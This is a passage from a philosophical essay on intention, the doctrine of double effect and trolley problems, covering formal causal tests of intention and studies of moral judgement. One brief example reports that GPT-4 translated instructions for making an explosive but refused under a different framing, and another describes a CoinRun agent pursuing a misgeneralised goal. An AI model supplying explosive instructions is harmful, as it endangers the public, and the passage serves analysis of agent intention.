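which is positive whenever $p$ is above 20%. If mistakes about trolleys were the only problem, a ban on pushing would save lives only if people who expected the plan to work were wrong more than four times in five. Kowalski therefore has to rely more on his other argument, that people would abuse the freedom to kill whenever their own calculations favoured it. This could easily be a good enough reason for a ban. But it is a reason about consequences, so it doesn't show that motives matter in themselves.

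### A test for intention

Some researchers have tried to define intention within a decision model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations specifying how each depends on the others. They ask what the agent would do if some effect of her action were going to happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this idea with the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so destroying it is a side effect.

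In a simplified form, an agent who does $a$ intends a set of effects $Y$ if there is an alternative $a'$ such that

$$EU(a) \le EU(a' \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it}),$$

and no smaller part of $Y$ would be enough to make this true. The second condition keeps out side effects. Otherwise we could add the car to the insurance money and count both as intended.

To apply the test to Mary and Bob, suppose that each death has a utility of −1 and nothing else matters. Pressing the button and pushing John are then both worth −1, and doing nothing is worth −5 in either case. The table shows what doing nothing would be worth if something were going to happen anyway:

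| What would happen anyway | Mary does nothing | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | −5 | −5 |
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| A trolley hits the one man | −6 | −1 |

Both agents intend to save the five, since they would have no reason to act if the five were safe. They differ in the last row. If another trolley were about to hit the man on the side track, Mary would still press the button, because the five would still be in danger. If John were about to slip and fall in front of the trolley, it would stop without Bob's help, and doing nothing would be as good as pushing. Bob therefore intends the trolley to hit John, but Mary doesn't intend it to hit the man on the side track.

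Mary and Bob have the same expected utilities, so a decision table can't distinguish them. The test also requires information about whether the five survive because of the collision or independently of it. It doesn't require a separate list of goals, because an agent's utilities and her beliefs about causes are enough to work out which effects she intends. Kowalski is right that the ordinary table omits this causal information, but a decision theorist can add it without adopting his whole model.

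The test also distinguishes the two passengers at the beginning of this section. If the second passenger cares only about her enemy's death, she would have no reason to press the button if he were about to die anyway. The two passengers have different utilities, so an ordinary table could show the difference between them if it used each passenger's own values.

### What the test can't settle

Whether an agent intends a death depends on how someone models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the loop version of the trolley problem. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, she intends the death. They suggest combining the two if she can't imagine one without the other. This is reasonable, but it brings back the problem of closeness. A rule against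 intending death would give opposite verdicts on the same action, depending on the choice of variables.

The test's result also depends on which alternatives are available. In one of their examples, a philanthropist can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If he were going to get its five schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 9, so under the test he counts as intending to help schools. He doesn't count as intending to help clinics, although he cares about them equally. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he counts as intending both.

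Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best one she thinks possible. This lets them say that a surgeon whose patient dies did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to influence whether the best possible result happens. They imagine a program that chooses videos to keep a user watching. The best result for the program is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but no video it shows can cause this. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the only case in which the program intends the user to watch is the one where the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues correct this by counting an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affects it.

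Even the corrected test doesn't always identify what moved someone. The neighbour has two sufficient reasons for carrying an umbrella: staying dry and returning it. If each is worth 2 and carrying the umbrella is worth −1, she gets 3 by taking it. She would still take it if one of these results were guaranteed anyway, because leaving it would then be worth only 2, but she would leave it if both were guaranteed, because that would be worth 4. The test therefore counts both as intended, even if she was thinking only of the rain.

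Ward and colleagues also propose a version for observers who don't know an agent's utilities. They change the situation so that an outcome will happen anyway, then see whether the agent behaves differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin right in front of it, the program still headed for the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

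This version can give the wrong answer if the change also alters something else. The language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their original one if an agent always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only for a definite gain, but few real agents are that consistent.

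### Putting the prohibition into the ranking

A consequentialist who wants to keep the expected-utility rule can assign a separate penalty to killing someone as a means. If the penalty is $k$, pushing John is worth $-1-k$ and doing nothing is still worth $-5$, so Bob should not push if $k$ is greater than 4. The penalty does not apply to Mary because she does not use the man on the side track as a means. The ordinary formula then leads to the same choices as the principle of double effect in both cases.

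A ranking can also include outcomes in which someone breaks a rule, as with the library fine. Kowalski and Satoh discuss a puzzle in which a person must not murder, but anyone who does ought to do it gently. A ranking can put no murder first, gentle murder second and cruel murder last.

But with a finite penalty, Bob should still push John if doing so saves enough people. If $k = 100$, saving 102 is enough. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It would also mean that no number of lives could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone as a means. Many people may be happy with a large finite penalty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments in which more participants approved of pulling the lever when there were more people on the main track. This is evidence that the number of lives saved matters to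 people when the death is a side effect, though they may be less flexible about using someone as a means.

The penalty also has to depend on who does the killing. Suppose two other bystanders are each about to push someone off a bridge, and Bob can prevent both killings only by pushing John. If every such killing is equally bad, he should push John, because one killing is better than two. A traditional moral prohibition would still forbid it. To match that prohibition, his ranking has to give extra weight to killings he commits himself.

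This reply defends decision theory better than it defends consequentialism, although Kowalski treats the two as closely connected. Someone who describes the outcome as "I kill one man to stop a trolley" can keep the expected-utility formula, but she can no longer say that two bombings with the same number of deaths must be equally bad.

### Motives as evidence

A stricter consequentialist can say that motives matter because they help us predict what people will do next. The passenger with the grudge would have pressed the button even if the main track had been empty, while the other passenger would not have. They did the same thing this time, but anyone deciding whether to trust them with another train should want to know why. The formal tests measure this kind of difference, since they are based on what an agent would do if circumstances changed.

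Kowalski argues similarly that if Bob has no constraint against killing and pushes John for a good purpose, we may condemn the act because the same lack of constraint could lead to very bad results on other occasions. People do seem to judge one another this way. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that people who endorse sacrifice in trolley problems appear less trustworthy and less attractive as social partners. In their own data, people were less willing to sacrifice one for five in countries where it is harder to form new relationships (the correlation was 0.67 in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case). That fits the idea that people avoid opinions that could lose them friends they can't easily replace, but countries differ in many other ways.

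This reply explains why we should care about motives without giving them any value of their own. It also implies that motives stop mattering when there is nothing left to predict. If both passengers died the next day and nobody ever learned why they had pressed the button, the consequentialist would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who still thinks the second passenger did something worse really disagrees with consequentialism.

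### Intention or physical force?

Defenders of double effect often appeal to its fit with our intuitions about particular cases. This support is weaker if those intuitions respond to something other than whether the harm is intended. Greene and colleagues suggest that they respond partly to personal force, which is force from the agent's own muscles that hits the victim, as in pushing. They asked people about four versions of the footbridge case, in which a man pushes the victim with his hands, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trap door using a switch that is either nearby or far away. People judged pushing with the pole significantly less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Using hands instead of the pole made no significant difference, nor did the distance of the switch.

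In all four versions, Joe uses the victim's body to stop the trolley, so the doctrine of double effect gives no reason to prefer the trap door. Most people, on reflection, also wouldn't think it much better to kill someone with a trap door than with a pole. A consequentialist can therefore argue that at least part of the resistance to pushing comes from a reaction with little moral relevance.

Personal force can't explain everything, though. Greene and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier experiment, on a scale where 1 means forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory:

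| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Personal force lowered the ratings only when the harm was a means. Using harm as a means lowered them by 0.67 without personal force and by 1.61 with it. In a separate experiment with four new dilemmas, intention made no difference unless personal force was present. The two factors therefore seem to interact, and it is uncertain how much intention matters alone.

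Later studies found that both personal force and intention affect moral judgements. In *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014), Christensen, Flexas and colleagues used 46 revised dilemmas and found that judgements also depended on who benefited and whether the harm was avoidable. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports an effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries. Personal force clearly interacted with intention in the Western group, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive.

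The consequentialist can add that people are poor at identifying their own reasons. Joshua Greene describes an experiment in which shoppers tended to choose whichever of several identical items was on the right, then explained their choice by citing nonexistent differences. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) report that people generally mentioned physical contact when justifying their moral judgements, but not the difference between a means and a side effect. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that philosophers who build principles to fit their intuitions may be doing something similar to rationalising. If so, the popularity of a verdict on the footbridge case is poor evidence for double effect. But this doesn't show that the principle is false, since someone could defend it on other grounds, such as respect for the person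 who would be used.

### Explaining, judging and choosing

Much of the argument about motives fails to distinguish between explaining an action, judging the agent and deciding what to do. Motives are clearly necessary for explanation. Nobody would understand why Bob threw John off a bridge without knowing that he wanted to stop a trolley, or why the second passenger acted as she did without knowing about her grudge. The consequentialist can accept this, because it doesn't imply that either of them should have acted differently.

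Judging the agent usually requires considering both motives and consequences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that leaves intention out. It depends on how much more likely the action made a bad outcome than some alternative would have, and it is lower if that alternative would have required a sacrifice from the agent. Mary and Bob both raise one man's chance of death from 0 to 1 when they could have done nothing without any sacrifice, so each is fully blameworthy for his death by this measure. Distinguishing between them requires adding intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require intention for praise, so the passenger with the grudge would get none for saving the five. They cite Fiery Cushman's 2008 finding that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the outcome when deciding on punishment.

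Motives matter less in deciding what to do. In Kowalski's statement of double effect, an action is unacceptable if its goal is bad, even if its good consequences outweigh the bad ones. This implies that the passenger with the grudge should let five people die rather than press the button, although another passenger in her seat should press it. That is hard to believe, because she can still do what a better person would do even if she can't get rid of her grudge before the train arrives.

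Bob's situation is different because he can reject a plan for the way it uses John, whatever his own motives are. A rule against using people like this can therefore guide a decision, either as a constraint or as a penalty in the ranking. To apply it, Bob needs to know how his plan would work as well as how many people would survive. Whether he should follow the rule when four lives would be lost as a result is a moral question that he can't settle with the expected-utility formula or a tree of goals.
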